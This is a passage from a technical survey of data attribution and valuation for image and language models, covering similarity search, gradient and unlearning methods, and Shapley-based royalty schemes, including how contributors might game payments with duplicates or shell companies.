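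In an extreme case, an ensemble generated 3,731 digits using only black and white pixels. For 14 of them, removing any one of 190 groups of about 316 training digits did not change a single pixel. Small changes do not show in such images, because a pixel must switch completely to count as different.

In their 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford extended the trend to 100 million training pictures and predicted changes too small to see. This prediction is uncertain because 100 million is over 600 times the size of their largest training set. The trend also describes only averages. Even models trained on about a billion pictures occasionally produce near-copies, and removing the copied picture from the training set could change such an output completely.

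#### False attributions by similarity

Dai and Gifford also tested similarity search. They found the training picture closest to an output, removed the unit it belonged to and regenerated the image. If the same picture was still the closest, they counted the attribution as false. Removing any unit from the ensemble can change which picture is closest, so they divided the share of matches that stayed the same by the share that stayed the same when they removed a random unit instead. For example, if 60% of matches stay the same after removing the matched unit and 80% after removing a random one, the false attribution rate is 60/80, or 75%.

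The rate rose with the size of the training set, for both pixel distance and embeddings. The test is strict because a picture that is still the output's closest match after being removed from the training set counts as a false attribution, even if it had moved the original output slightly towards itself.

Even in small training sets, a picture's similarity to an output only weakly predicted how much removing it would change that output. In the 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford retrained models on 384 pictures, leaving out one at a time. For each of 1,024 outputs, they compared the eight training pictures closest in pixel distance with the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two lists shared at least one picture for 283 outputs, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

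This is consistent with the tests in which removing hundreds or thousands of pictures changed an output, because a group of pictures can affect an output even if no single picture does.

#### What the score still reports

Suppose a training set of 400 million pictures includes 200,000 of lighthouses, and removing any one of them changes nothing. GMValuator would still divide the full credit for each generated lighthouse among the training pictures most similar to it. The total credit for all 200,000 pictures would measure how much of the output resembles them, which could help someone choose a group whose removal is worth testing.

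The photographer's share of that total would measure only how often her pictures are among the closest, not the effect of removing them, which may be close to zero.

### Embeddings trained to imitate a slower method

Ranking the pictures that matter as a group is still possible, and gradient and unlearning methods usually do this better than similarity. They are also much slower. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, try to get the accuracy of a slow method at the speed of a similarity search. They use an improved version of the 2024 unlearning method as a "teacher" and train an embedding, the "student", to reproduce its rankings:

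1. Generate 5,000 images with a model trained on MS-COCO.
2. For each image, find the 10,000 nearest training pictures with DINO and rank them with the teacher.
3. Join the DINO embedding of each picture to the CLIP embedding of its caption, and pass the result through a small network to get a new embedding.
4. Train the small network until the cosine similarity between a generated image and a training picture predicts the teacher's rank.

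If $\pi$ is the rank divided by 10,000 and $c$ is the cosine similarity, the loss for one pair is

$$-\pi\log p-(1-\pi)\log(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}},$$

where training also fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The loss is lowest when the prediction $p$ equals $\pi$. In one case out of ten, the researchers use a random picture from outside the shortlist and give it the worst rank, so that the student also learns to recognise unrelated pictures.

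They tested the student on the 110 MS-COCO images from the earlier leave-K-out comparison:

| Method | Time per generated image | Loss rise, K = 500 (×10⁻³) | Loss rise, K = 4,000 (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| DINO and captions, before training | 0.02 seconds | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| DINO and captions, after training | 0.02 seconds | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 |
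| Teacher | 2.3 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 |

In the test with 4,000 pictures removed, training the student closed about half the gap between ordinary similarity and the teacher. By this measure, the student was nearly as good as D-TRAK, and it was much faster.

The student learns only the order of the training pictures. When Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the teacher's scores instead, its ranking accuracy (mean average precision) fell from 0.724 to 0.009. Having only ranks is a problem for valuing data, because adding them up would treat an output with one dominant source the same as an output with thousands of weak ones.

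The shortlist also limits what the student can learn. A picture of a foggy lighthouse might have influenced a street scene without being among its nearest neighbours, and if the random draw picked it, the student would learn that it was irrelevant. On MS-COCO, restricting the teacher to a shortlist made no difference for the top 500 pictures. For the top 4,000, it reduced the rise in loss from about 10.7 to 9.7, which suggests that the shortlists missed some influential pictures.

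#### Trying it on Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues then trained a student for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with LAION-400M as the training set. Preparing the teacher's rankings for training and validation took 15,150 GPU hours, about three for each of 5,050 generated images, even though the teacher ranked only 20,000 LAION pictures per image, chosen at random from the 100,000 nearest by CLIP.

The student learned to predict these rankings only when it had access to the captions. The teacher often ranked pictures highly when they matched words in the prompt better than they matched the generated image. For a prompt about a warrior's helmet, it ranked helmets above faces wearing helmets. For another that mentioned magical owls, it ranked pictures of owls highly, although the generated image had no owls.

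This may be how Stable Diffusion learned, or the teacher may be unreliable for such a large model. Retraining could settle the question but is too expensive, so the test shows only that the student imitates its teacher. The choice of teacher matters a great deal because attribution methods differ widely in which pictures they rank highest. Serrà and colleagues compared the top-ranked pictures of different methods and found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of them.

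#### TIDE

Liu and colleagues use TID, their gradient method, as the teacher for a student called TIDE. To embed a picture, TIDE runs a noisy copy through the generator, adds up the internal signals from the generator's 12 blocks, and uses a small network to reduce them to 768 numbers. This network has 3.2 million parameters, about 3% as many as the generator.

TIDE doesn't need a stored collection of rankings. At each training step, the program adds the same noise to 128 training pictures and runs them through the generator. It then computes both the teacher's score $\tau_{ij}$ and the student's cosine similarity $\rho_{ij}$ for every pair. For a picture $i$ and two others $j$ and $k$, where the teacher scores $j$ higher, the loss is

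$$\bigl|D(r_{ij})-D(r_{ik})\bigr|\,\log\!\bigl(1+e^{-\alpha(\rho_{ij}-\rho_{ik})}\bigr),\qquad D(r)=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the teacher's rank for $j$ and training also fits $\alpha$. Training averages this over all such triples, using the first factor as a weight. The second factor is small when the student also puts $j$ well above $k$. Confusing ranks 1 and 2 has a weight of 0.37, over 1,000 times the weight for ranks 100 and 101. The loss therefore concentrates on the top of the list.

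In the retraining test that compares each method with random removal, TIDE had an AUC of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, 0.85 on ArtBench-10 and 0.75 on MS-COCO. It did about as well as TID on CIFAR-10 and somewhat worse on the other two. TIDE did far better than DINO on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, but their results on MS-COCO were too close to say which was better.

TIDE takes milliseconds per generated image. That is faster than generating the image and 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than TID. The developer must first run every training picture through the generator and store its embedding. The main test used 32 noisy copies of each picture, but one copy worked about as well.

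The developer also has to train a new student for every model and training set. Liu and colleagues tested TIDE only on generators with about 100 million parameters and images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, so its accuracy for a model like Stable Diffusion is unknown. Near-duplicates remain a problem because they will probably cause almost identical signals in the generator.

### Valuing groups by unlearning them

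If single pictures have no measurable effect, one can value a whole class, style or portfolio. The direct method is to train a model without the group and compare it with the original. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, replace this retraining with unlearning. They start from the full model, with parameters $\theta$, and fine-tune a copy, $\theta_{-k}$, to forget group $k$. The group's score for a generated image $\hat x$ is

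$$\mathrm{ELBO}(\hat x;\theta)-\mathrm{ELBO}(\hat x;\theta_{-k}).$$

The ELBO is a computable lower bound on the log-probability a model assigns to an image. A positive score means the full model fits the image better than the copy does.

To make a copy of the model forget lighthouses, the program adds noise to a lighthouse picture and trains the copy to denoise it towards the most similar pictures from the remaining groups. It weights those pictures using the formula for the best possible denoiser. A second part of the loss keeps the copy's predictions for the remaining pictures close to the original model's. For a text-to-image model, the program takes a prompt that describes the style to be forgotten and substitutes a different style. It then trains the copy to respond to the unchanged prompt as the original model responds to the changed one.

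Murata and colleagues compared the group each method ranked first with the results of retraining the model without each group. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,048 generated images and ten classes. For artistic styles, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles and compared 16 of them on 320 images. The CLIP method averages a generated image's similarity to all the pictures in a group.

| Method | CIFAR-10, same top class | CIFAR-10, total time | Styles, same top style | Styles, total time |
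|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.2% | under 1 minute | 33.8% | under 1 minute |
| DAS, added up by group | 71.6% | 35 hours | – | – |
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours | 45.6% | 9 hours |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours | – | 46 hours |

Similarity did fairly well on CIFAR-10, perhaps because recognising the class of an image is often enough. It was much less accurate for styles, though still well above the 6% expected from guessing. GUDA's lead over DAS on CIFAR-10 was too small to mean much, but GUDA was much faster.

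The rest of GUDA's ranking is less reliable. Its rank correlation with retraining over all groups was only 0.27 for classes and 0.24 for styles. The retrained models in the style test all started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion, so the test measured the effect of leaving a style out of fine-tuning. Similar works in Stable Diffusion's original training data could still influence every model.

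GUDA requires the model's parameters and the training pictures, divided into non-overlapping groups. The developer must also make and store one copy of the model per group. Unlearning one style took about 27 minutes, so unlearning 2,108 artists would take about 40 days on the same hardware. If dilution affects artists as strongly as Dai and Gifford found, many of the scores would be close to zero.

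### Building a model so that sources can be removed exactly

GUDA only approximates a retrained model. A developer who plans ahead can avoid the approximation. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, keep a pretrained model fixed and train a separate small add-on for each source, such as one artist's portfolio. The add-ons are LoRAs, sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. For a prompt $c$, the program combines them as

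$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_g w_g(c)\,\Delta\theta_g,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the fixed model, $\Delta\theta_g$ is the add-on for source $g$ and $w_g(c)$ is its weight. To remove a source, the program deletes its add-on and recalculates the weights.

The result is exactly the model the developer would have built without that source if three conditions hold. The shared settings, including the base model, must be the same whichever sources are present. Each add-on must depend only on its own source's data. The program must calculate the weights by a fixed rule from the prompt, the current state of the image and the available add-ons. A selector trained on all sources would break the last condition because it would still carry information from the deleted source.

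The weights themselves come from a kind of similarity score. The program splits the prompt into units, such as the whole prompt and its individual words. The relevance $r_g(u)$ measures how much better unit $u$ fits the captions of source $g$ than a set of reference prompts. In the simplest version, the share of source $g$ is

$$\frac{r_g(u)}{w_0+\sum_h r_h(u)},$$

and $w_g(c)$ is its largest share in any unit. Suppose the relevance of the word "lighthouse" is 6 for the photographer and 3 for her colleague, and the constant $w_0$ is 1. Their shares are 0.6 and 0.3. Without her add-on, the colleague's share rises to 3/4, or 0.75. In this design, resemblance helps determine how much the model uses a source, instead of serving as an estimate afterwards.

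Murata and colleagues tested the method on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, with nine synthetic sources: four virtual artists and five invented characters. Some prompts required a particular character in the style of a suitable artist. The best version got both the character and the style right in 64% of images, compared with 21% for a single add-on trained on all the data and none when the add-ons were weighted equally. For each of seven ways of combining the add-ons, all 72 removals tested gave a result bit-for-bit identical to building the model without the source.

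Even exact removal does not separate the effects of near-duplicates. When the researchers added a near-duplicate of a character's source, the character disappeared from the generated images only when they deleted both. Because the program can test any combination of sources without retraining, it can find sources that substitute for each other and, for a small number of sources, calculate Shapley values from the actual results.

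The developer has to keep the sources separate from the start, then train and store an add-on for each. The method cannot remove a source from a model already trained on all the data together, or from the base model. If the photographer's lighthouse pictures were already in SDXL's training set, deleting her add-on would not remove what SDXL had learned from them.

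## Scoring data for language models

A single sentence from a language model can draw on many training documents in different ways. Suppose a model writes, "Completed in 1611, the lighthouse at Cordouan still guides ships." The date may come from a few history pages, the sentence structure from millions of unrelated texts and the tone from travel guides. The documents that taught the model grammar can be about entirely different subjects, so a similarity score will mostly miss them.

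In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) studied grammar and facts separately. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same texts without the sentences that showed a chosen property. One property was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Without those sentences, the largest model's accuracy at recognising correct usage fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

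Facts were harder to remove. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both places, and sentences that named only one of them unless that name was too common. They did this for every fact that the full model had learned. A model trained on all of Wikipedia knew roughly 660 of the tested facts, and the model trained without the deleted sentences failed on only 261 of these. It probably guessed many of the others from indirect clues, since the test offered a list of possible answers.

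### Shared words and embeddings

BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with a query, which here is the generated text. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, use this version:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_w c_q(w)\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\frac{c_d(w)}{c_d(w)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\ell_d/\bar\ell\right)}$$

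Here $c_q(w)$ and $c_d(w)$ count how often word $w$ occurs in the query and the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$. The document's length is $\ell_d$, and the average document length is $\bar\ell$. The user chooses the constants $k_1$ and $b$, often 1.2 and 0.75.

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. If "lighthouse" appears in 1,000 of a million documents, its weight is 6.9, while "the", which appears in 990,000, has a weight of 0.01. The last fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, it is 0.45 for one mention of "lighthouse" and only 0.89 for ten. The fraction also lowers the scores of long documents, which are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

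BM25 doesn't match synonyms, so a page about the "beacon" at Cordouan matches only on the place name. Text embeddings can. Gecko, for example, turns a passage into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning, and cosine similarity then measures how close two passages are, as with pictures. But a long document has only one embedding, and a single sentence about Cordouan may barely affect it.

GMValuator's formula could also use distances between text embeddings, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on images and left other kinds of data to future work.

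### Exact matching with OLMoTrace

A third approach is to look for strings of words that occur in both the output and the training set. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the OLMo language models, whose training data are open. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows. All positions followed by "lighthouse at Cordouan" are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps. To find the longest match that starts at a given token of the model's reply, the program looks up where the rest of the reply would belong in the list. The longest match is always with one of the two neighbouring entries. OLMoTrace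 then works as follows:

1. Find the longest match starting at each token, and drop any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches may not run past the end of a sentence or contain incomplete words at either end.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keep the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply.
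3. Retrieve up to ten passages for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the reply as the query.

For replies averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk storage and no graphics processor.

Liu and colleagues caution against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. A match shows that the same words occur in the training set, and the user can open the document to see the context. The document may be about something else, however. When GPT-4o rated the top five documents for each reply, it judged only 55% of them to be on topic.

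The random choice in step 3 also makes the results unsuitable for summing into data values. If 5,000 documents contain a phrase, ten chosen at random would receive all the credit.

Small changes to a copied text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match with the original, leaving short fragments that occur in many programs. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on those longer than 15.

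### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared BM25 and Gecko with a gradient method, TrackStar. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages containing 160 billion tokens. For 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, each method then selected ten passages, and the researchers measured two things:

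- **Whether a passage states the fact.** For C4, a separate language model judged this. In a second test, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in which the facts were already labelled.
- **Whether a passage changes the prediction.** The researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for each of the ten passages and took the average.

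| Method | C4: fact in top ten | C4: rise in probability | Wikipedia: fact in top ten | Wikipedia: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% | 79.4% | 0.31% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | – | 0.52% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction more than twice as much as theirs did, and more than the labelled sentences did.

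The test of predictions trains the model on a passage once more, which is different from removing the passage and retraining, especially if the training set contains other copies. The test may also favour TrackStar, because both use the gradients of the finished model. But using these gradients doesn't guarantee a good result. When the researchers multiplied gradients without first scaling them to equal length, the selected C4 passages raised the probability by only 0.04%.

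*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives some support to such one-step tests. When researchers removed the texts its method ranked highest and retrained the model, the loss rose in line with the one-step results. They checked this for only one method and five prompts.

#### Why the rankings differ

A model can reach the right answer without a document that states it. Chang and colleagues found that many of TrackStar's passages mentioned only the answer, which may make the model more likely to give that answer to any similar question. Other passages gave clues. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, whose name may have suggested Ethiopia.

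Sindlinger and colleagues saw the same pattern. Among the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each fact, 66% named only one of the two things in the fact and 19% named both. For grammar, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself".

Gradient methods can also miss a document because the model has learned it too well. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, which is only 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A widely repeated fact may therefore have almost no gradient by the end of training, even though the model learned it from the documents that state it. Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved were irrelevant, and these were often long or repetitive.

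The two rankings became more similar in larger models and with more training, as TrackStar found more passages that stated the facts. But they still differed greatly even in the largest model.

### Retraining without the matching documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested BM25 by retraining. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The training set contained 11,522 examples labelled as stating one of these facts. They used each method to remove the same number of examples, then fine-tuned the original model again on the rest.

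The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell compared with retraining on everything. The last column covers other facts of the same types, such as other people's birthplaces.

| Examples removed by | Share of labelled examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 100% | 9 ± 3 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 | 2.4 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 ± 2 | 4.2 |
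| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 ± 2 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, modified | 28% | 46 ± 3 | 13.9 |

Removing every labelled statement of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC, a slow but relatively accurate gradient method, lowered it more than three times as much, even though they included far fewer of these statements. Some of those examples seem to have taught the model what kind of answer to give, since accuracy on similar facts also fell.

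BM25 did at least as well as TRAK, so gradient methods did not always beat similarity. The standard errors are larger for BM25 and the labels because the researchers retrained only three times for each, compared with eight times for the gradient methods.

The modified version of EK-FAC uses a loss whose gradient lacks the factor $1-p$, so tokens that the model predicts confidently still contribute to the score. It also scores a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. The new loss accounted for nearly all the improvement.

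#### When word matching works

How well BM25 finds the source of a fact depends on whether the question and the document share rare words. Yu and colleagues also taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. BM25 found nearly all the relevant documents because each function had a unique name. In the fact-tracing test of *DATE-LM* (2025), however, attribution methods consistently did better than both BM25 and a comparison of the model's internal representations. According to *DATE-LM*, similarity did better in earlier tests because those tests relied on shared words.

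A possible compromise is to shortlist documents with BM25 and rank them with a gradient method, much as GMValuator re-ranks its shortlist with a slower measure. Anders and colleagues examined this idea for 100 prompts and 100,000 training documents. For OLMo2-1B, the top 100 documents by BM25 and by EK-FAC had 11 in common on average, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. BM25 scores separated EK-FAC's top 100 from random documents with an AUC of only 0.63, so a BM25 shortlist would miss many documents that EK-FAC scores as influential. The study did not retrain any models to check the EK-FAC rankings.

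### LoGra: searching by gradient

A gradient method doesn't need a shortlist if someone has already computed and stored the gradients of all the training texts. But for a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes even at reduced precision. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoGra, a method for producing much shorter versions of these gradients.

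In each layer of a language model, the gradient is a sum of products. For each token $t$, every number $a_t$ entering the layer is multiplied by every number in $e_t$, the error signal that returns to the layer's output during training. LoGra shortens both lists before multiplying them:

$$\tilde g=\sum_t (P_{\text{in}}\,a_t)\otimes(P_{\text{out}}\,e_t)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means all pairwise products, and $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are small matrices. In the largest experiments, each shortened list had 64 numbers, giving 4,096 products per layer. The method never has to compute the full gradient. Choe and colleagues estimate that the matrices for an 8-billion-parameter model take about 1 gigabyte, while an ordinary projection to a similar length would need 128 terabytes.

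The program stores the short gradients on disk, like embeddings. For each new output, it computes a short gradient and compares it with the stored ones, using the same kind of formula as the gradient methods for images. Two texts can therefore count as similar without sharing any words. The program also scales the scores so that texts with unusually large gradients don't dominate the results.

#### Scale and cost

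Choe and colleagues applied LoGra to Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. The stored gradients took 3.5 terabytes, several hundred times as much space as the text. At the reported speed, computing them takes about 59 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Comparing them with 256 outputs then takes less than two hours, while EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours because it recomputes the training gradients for every batch of outputs. At the quoted price of $4 an hour, LoGra would cost about $240 for the initial computation and $7 for the comparison, while EK-FAC would cost about $45,000.

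A billion tokens is a small part of a modern training set. At the same rate, the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches would need about 16,000 terabytes of storage and 270,000 hours of computation. TrackStar's stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) tests a more compact form of storage on GPT-2, using both the LDS and retraining.

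#### Tests of LoGra

Choe and colleagues ran the retraining tests of LoGra on small models, namely two image classifiers and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. They removed the highest-ranked items and also measured the LDS. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC but clearly better than the other methods, including similarity between the models' internal representations.

For the large models, the paper reports only an inspection of the results. The top texts for Llama 3 generally resembled its replies in subject or style. Those for Pythia-1.4B, a weaker model, sometimes didn't. For its reply about household robots, the top text was a news report about a criminal sentencing. The paper suggests that incoherent replies may produce uninformative gradients, or that the billion tokens may have contained nothing more relevant.

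It is also uncertain whether Llama 3 was trained on these texts. The researchers assume it was trained on most of them, but LoGra, like a similarity search, would also score texts outside the model's training data.

Yu and colleagues included LoGra in their tests with invented functions. On average, it ranked only 8% of the relevant documents at the top, while BM25 found practically all of them. Changing the loss to remove the factor $1-p$ raised LoGra's figure to 89% without requiring more storage per text. But when the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions, the figure fell to 3%. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 74%. Selecting tokens this way would be harder with LoGra's stored gradients, because each one already combines all the tokens of a text.

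## Using the scores to pay contributors

A developer can turn data values into payments by dividing a sum of money in proportion to them. In the earlier example with two generated samples and four training items, the values added up to 1.2, so out of 1,200 dollars, the owner of $x_1$ would receive about 308 dollars and the owner of $x_2$ about 411. A developer could divide money this way using any list of positive numbers, so contributors will also want to know whether a picture that made no difference can earn money, and whether someone can earn more by submitting the same pictures in a different way.

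### Testing the scores against the Shapley conditions

The four conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value are a reasonable first test. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, paraphrase two of them as "same contribution, same value" (symmetry) and "no contribution, no value" (the null-player condition). The other two are efficiency (the values add up to the total) and additivity (values for separate purposes add up).

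GMValuator satisfies additivity, which means that a picture's value for January's outputs plus its value for February's equals its value for both months together. At a fixed price per point, the contributor's total payment is therefore the same however often the developer pays.

GMValuator meets efficiency only in a limited sense. Its scores for each output add up to that output's quality rating, whereas Shapley values add up to the gain from training on the data. Suppose a model trained on public-domain pictures already drew lighthouses well, and adding licensed pictures changed nothing. The licensed pictures would all have Shapley values of zero, but GMValuator would still divide the full quality rating of each generated lighthouse among its nearest neighbours.

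The null-player condition fails for the same reason. The training program might skip one of the photographer's pictures because the file is too small, while the picture stays in the collection that GMValuator searches. The model would be identical without that picture, yet the picture earns as much as an equally close one that the model did learn from. Her foggy lighthouses may also help the model draw foggy streets but earn nothing from those images.

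Symmetry fails too, because two pictures with equal effects on the model can lie at different distances from its outputs. Even two identical pictures can earn different amounts if they tie for the last of the $k$ places and only one is included.

### What a second copy earns

Yang and colleagues define their method for a training set without duplicates. Sample A from the worked example shows how much depends on this. It has a quality of 0.8, and with $k=3$ its neighbours $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are at distances of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50. If the owner of $x_1$ submits a second copy, both copies make the list and $x_3$ drops out. The owner's score becomes

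$$0.8\times\frac{2e^{-0.20}}{2e^{-0.20}+e^{-0.35}}=0.559.$$

| Owner of | One copy of $x_1$ | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.308 | 0.559 | 0.800 |
| $x_2$ | 0.265 | 0.241 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.228 | 0 | 0 |

The second copy raises the owner's income from this sample by 82%, and a third copy gives the owner the entire payment. The calculation assumes that the output stays the same, but in practice duplicates make a model more likely to memorise a picture, so the copies could also bring later outputs closer to it.

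Contributors can also earn more by submitting copies when the neighbour list is longer. The photographer's 50 pictures shared 6,000 neighbour places evenly with 3,000 other lighthouse pictures, so hers filled about 98 of them. If she submitted ten versions of each picture, her 500 files would fill about 857 places, and her score would rise from about 2 to 17.

A developer can find identical files easily, but finding cropped, mirrored or recoloured versions requires a similarity threshold. A stricter threshold catches more altered copies but may also delete honest work, such as several photos from the same evening. When two owners submit near-duplicates, the developer also has to decide whose picture to keep, and the other owner will earn nothing from theirs.

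Another option is to count each owner only once per output, using their closest picture. Extra copies under the same name would then earn nothing, but an owner could register the copies under several names. A similar trick works against some royalty schemes based on the Shapley value.

### Royalties based on the Shapley value

In the proposal by Wang and colleagues, each copyright owner is one player. The value of a set of owners $S$ for an output $\hat x$ is

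$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(\hat x)}{p_\emptyset(\hat x)},$$

where $p_S$ is the probability density under a model trained with those owners' data and $p_\emptyset$ is the density under a baseline model, for example one trained only on public-domain data. The developer computes each owner's Shapley value $\phi_i$, replaces negative values with zero and pays owner $i$ the fraction $\phi_i/\sum_j\phi_j$ of the royalties.

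The researchers tested this with four painters, four brands' logos and five collections of text. Four owners give only 16 combinations of data, so the calculation is manageable. The largest share generally went to the owner whose work matched the output. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of medical articles also scored highly. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and European Parliament proceedings, much of them in other languages, had a negative one. Unlike GMValuator's scores, these values can show that a source made an output less likely.

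The results were less convincing for outputs unrelated to any of the owners. When the model drew logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, whose images none of the four owners had supplied, the shares were nearly equal. Each owner would therefore receive about a quarter of the royalties for a logo to which it contributed little or nothing. Wang and colleagues consider the equal split a good result because it favours nobody. The shares depend only on the ratios between the owners' Shapley values, so four values of 0.01 produce the same shares as four values of 5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency loses its meaning when a scheme uses only these ratios.

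One remedy would be to vary the total paid to owners with their total contribution. The proposal instead lets the developer choose what part of the revenue goes to owners, though it also suggests a way to calculate that part. This method treats the developer as an extra player and gives every combination without the developer a value of zero. If two owners make separate contributions worth 6 and 4, the developer gets 5 and the owners get 3 and 2. If the owners' data are interchangeable, so that either set is enough on its own, the developer gets two thirds of the total and each owner gets a sixth. Owners whose work is easy to replace therefore lose part of their share to the developer as well as to each other.

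Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a few owners who each noticeably affect the model. A very small contributor's royalties would be tiny and could depend largely on randomness in training. To reduce computation, they suggest calculating shares for a random sample of transactions and using the average shares to divide the day's revenue.

### Splitting one owner into several

Suppose the photographer and a colleague have three lighthouse pictures each, and any one of the six is enough to teach a model to draw lighthouses. If each owner counts as one player, each gets half the value. If the colleague then sets up three companies and gives one picture to each, there are four interchangeable players who each get a quarter, so the colleague receives three quarters of the money for the same three pictures.

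Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. Write $g(s)$ for the average gain in performance from adding one more item to $s$ random items. They prove that splitting a group raises its expected total when, for every $s$,

$$g(s)+g(s+2)>2\,g(s+1).$$

This holds, for example, if each new item adds half as much as the one before. Such diminishing gains are common in machine learning.

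Lee and colleagues propose computing a Shapley value for every item and paying each owner the sum of the values of their items. In the example, each picture is worth a sixth, so the colleague gets half however many companies hold the pictures. They prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of the four Shapley conditions as well as a fifth condition, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other owners divide up their data.

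They tested it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30 logos from each of four brands. When they split the Google and Sprite logos into groups of 20 and 10, Wang and colleagues' scheme gave those two brands much larger shares. Even when the prompt asked for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each received more than Vodafone. Under the new rule, the split hardly changed the shares.

However, the new rule does not prevent copying. If the colleague submits a second copy of each of his pictures, six of the nine interchangeable pictures are his. The table shows his share under each rule.

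| What the colleague does | One player per owner | Sum of separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Submits three pictures | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Splits them among three companies | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Adds a copy of each under his own name | 1/2 | 2/3 |

GMValuator follows the pattern in the last column. It scores each picture separately, so an owner gains nothing by setting up extra companies but can gain by submitting copies. Counting each owner once per output has the opposite weakness, as the first column suggests, because an owner can gain by setting up companies but not by copying.

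Lee and colleagues recommend removing duplicates first, and they discuss value formulas that discourage owners from copying their own work. Some of these formulas still reward a person who contributes only copies of other people's valuable items. Preventing both copying and splitting for any measure of performance remains an open problem. Calculating the values also takes a lot of computing. Even with their fast approximation, the number of performance measurements grows at least in proportion to the number of items, and for a generative model each measurement normally requires training or fine-tuning.

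Data owners could also manipulate similarity scores by adding AI-generated images to their data, a risk Wang and colleagues warn about. If a developer retrains a model regularly, someone could generate images of popular scenes with the current version and submit them as training data for the next. These images would probably be very similar to future outputs and outrank the photographs from which the model learned to produce those scenes.

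### Similarity and influence as a basis for prices

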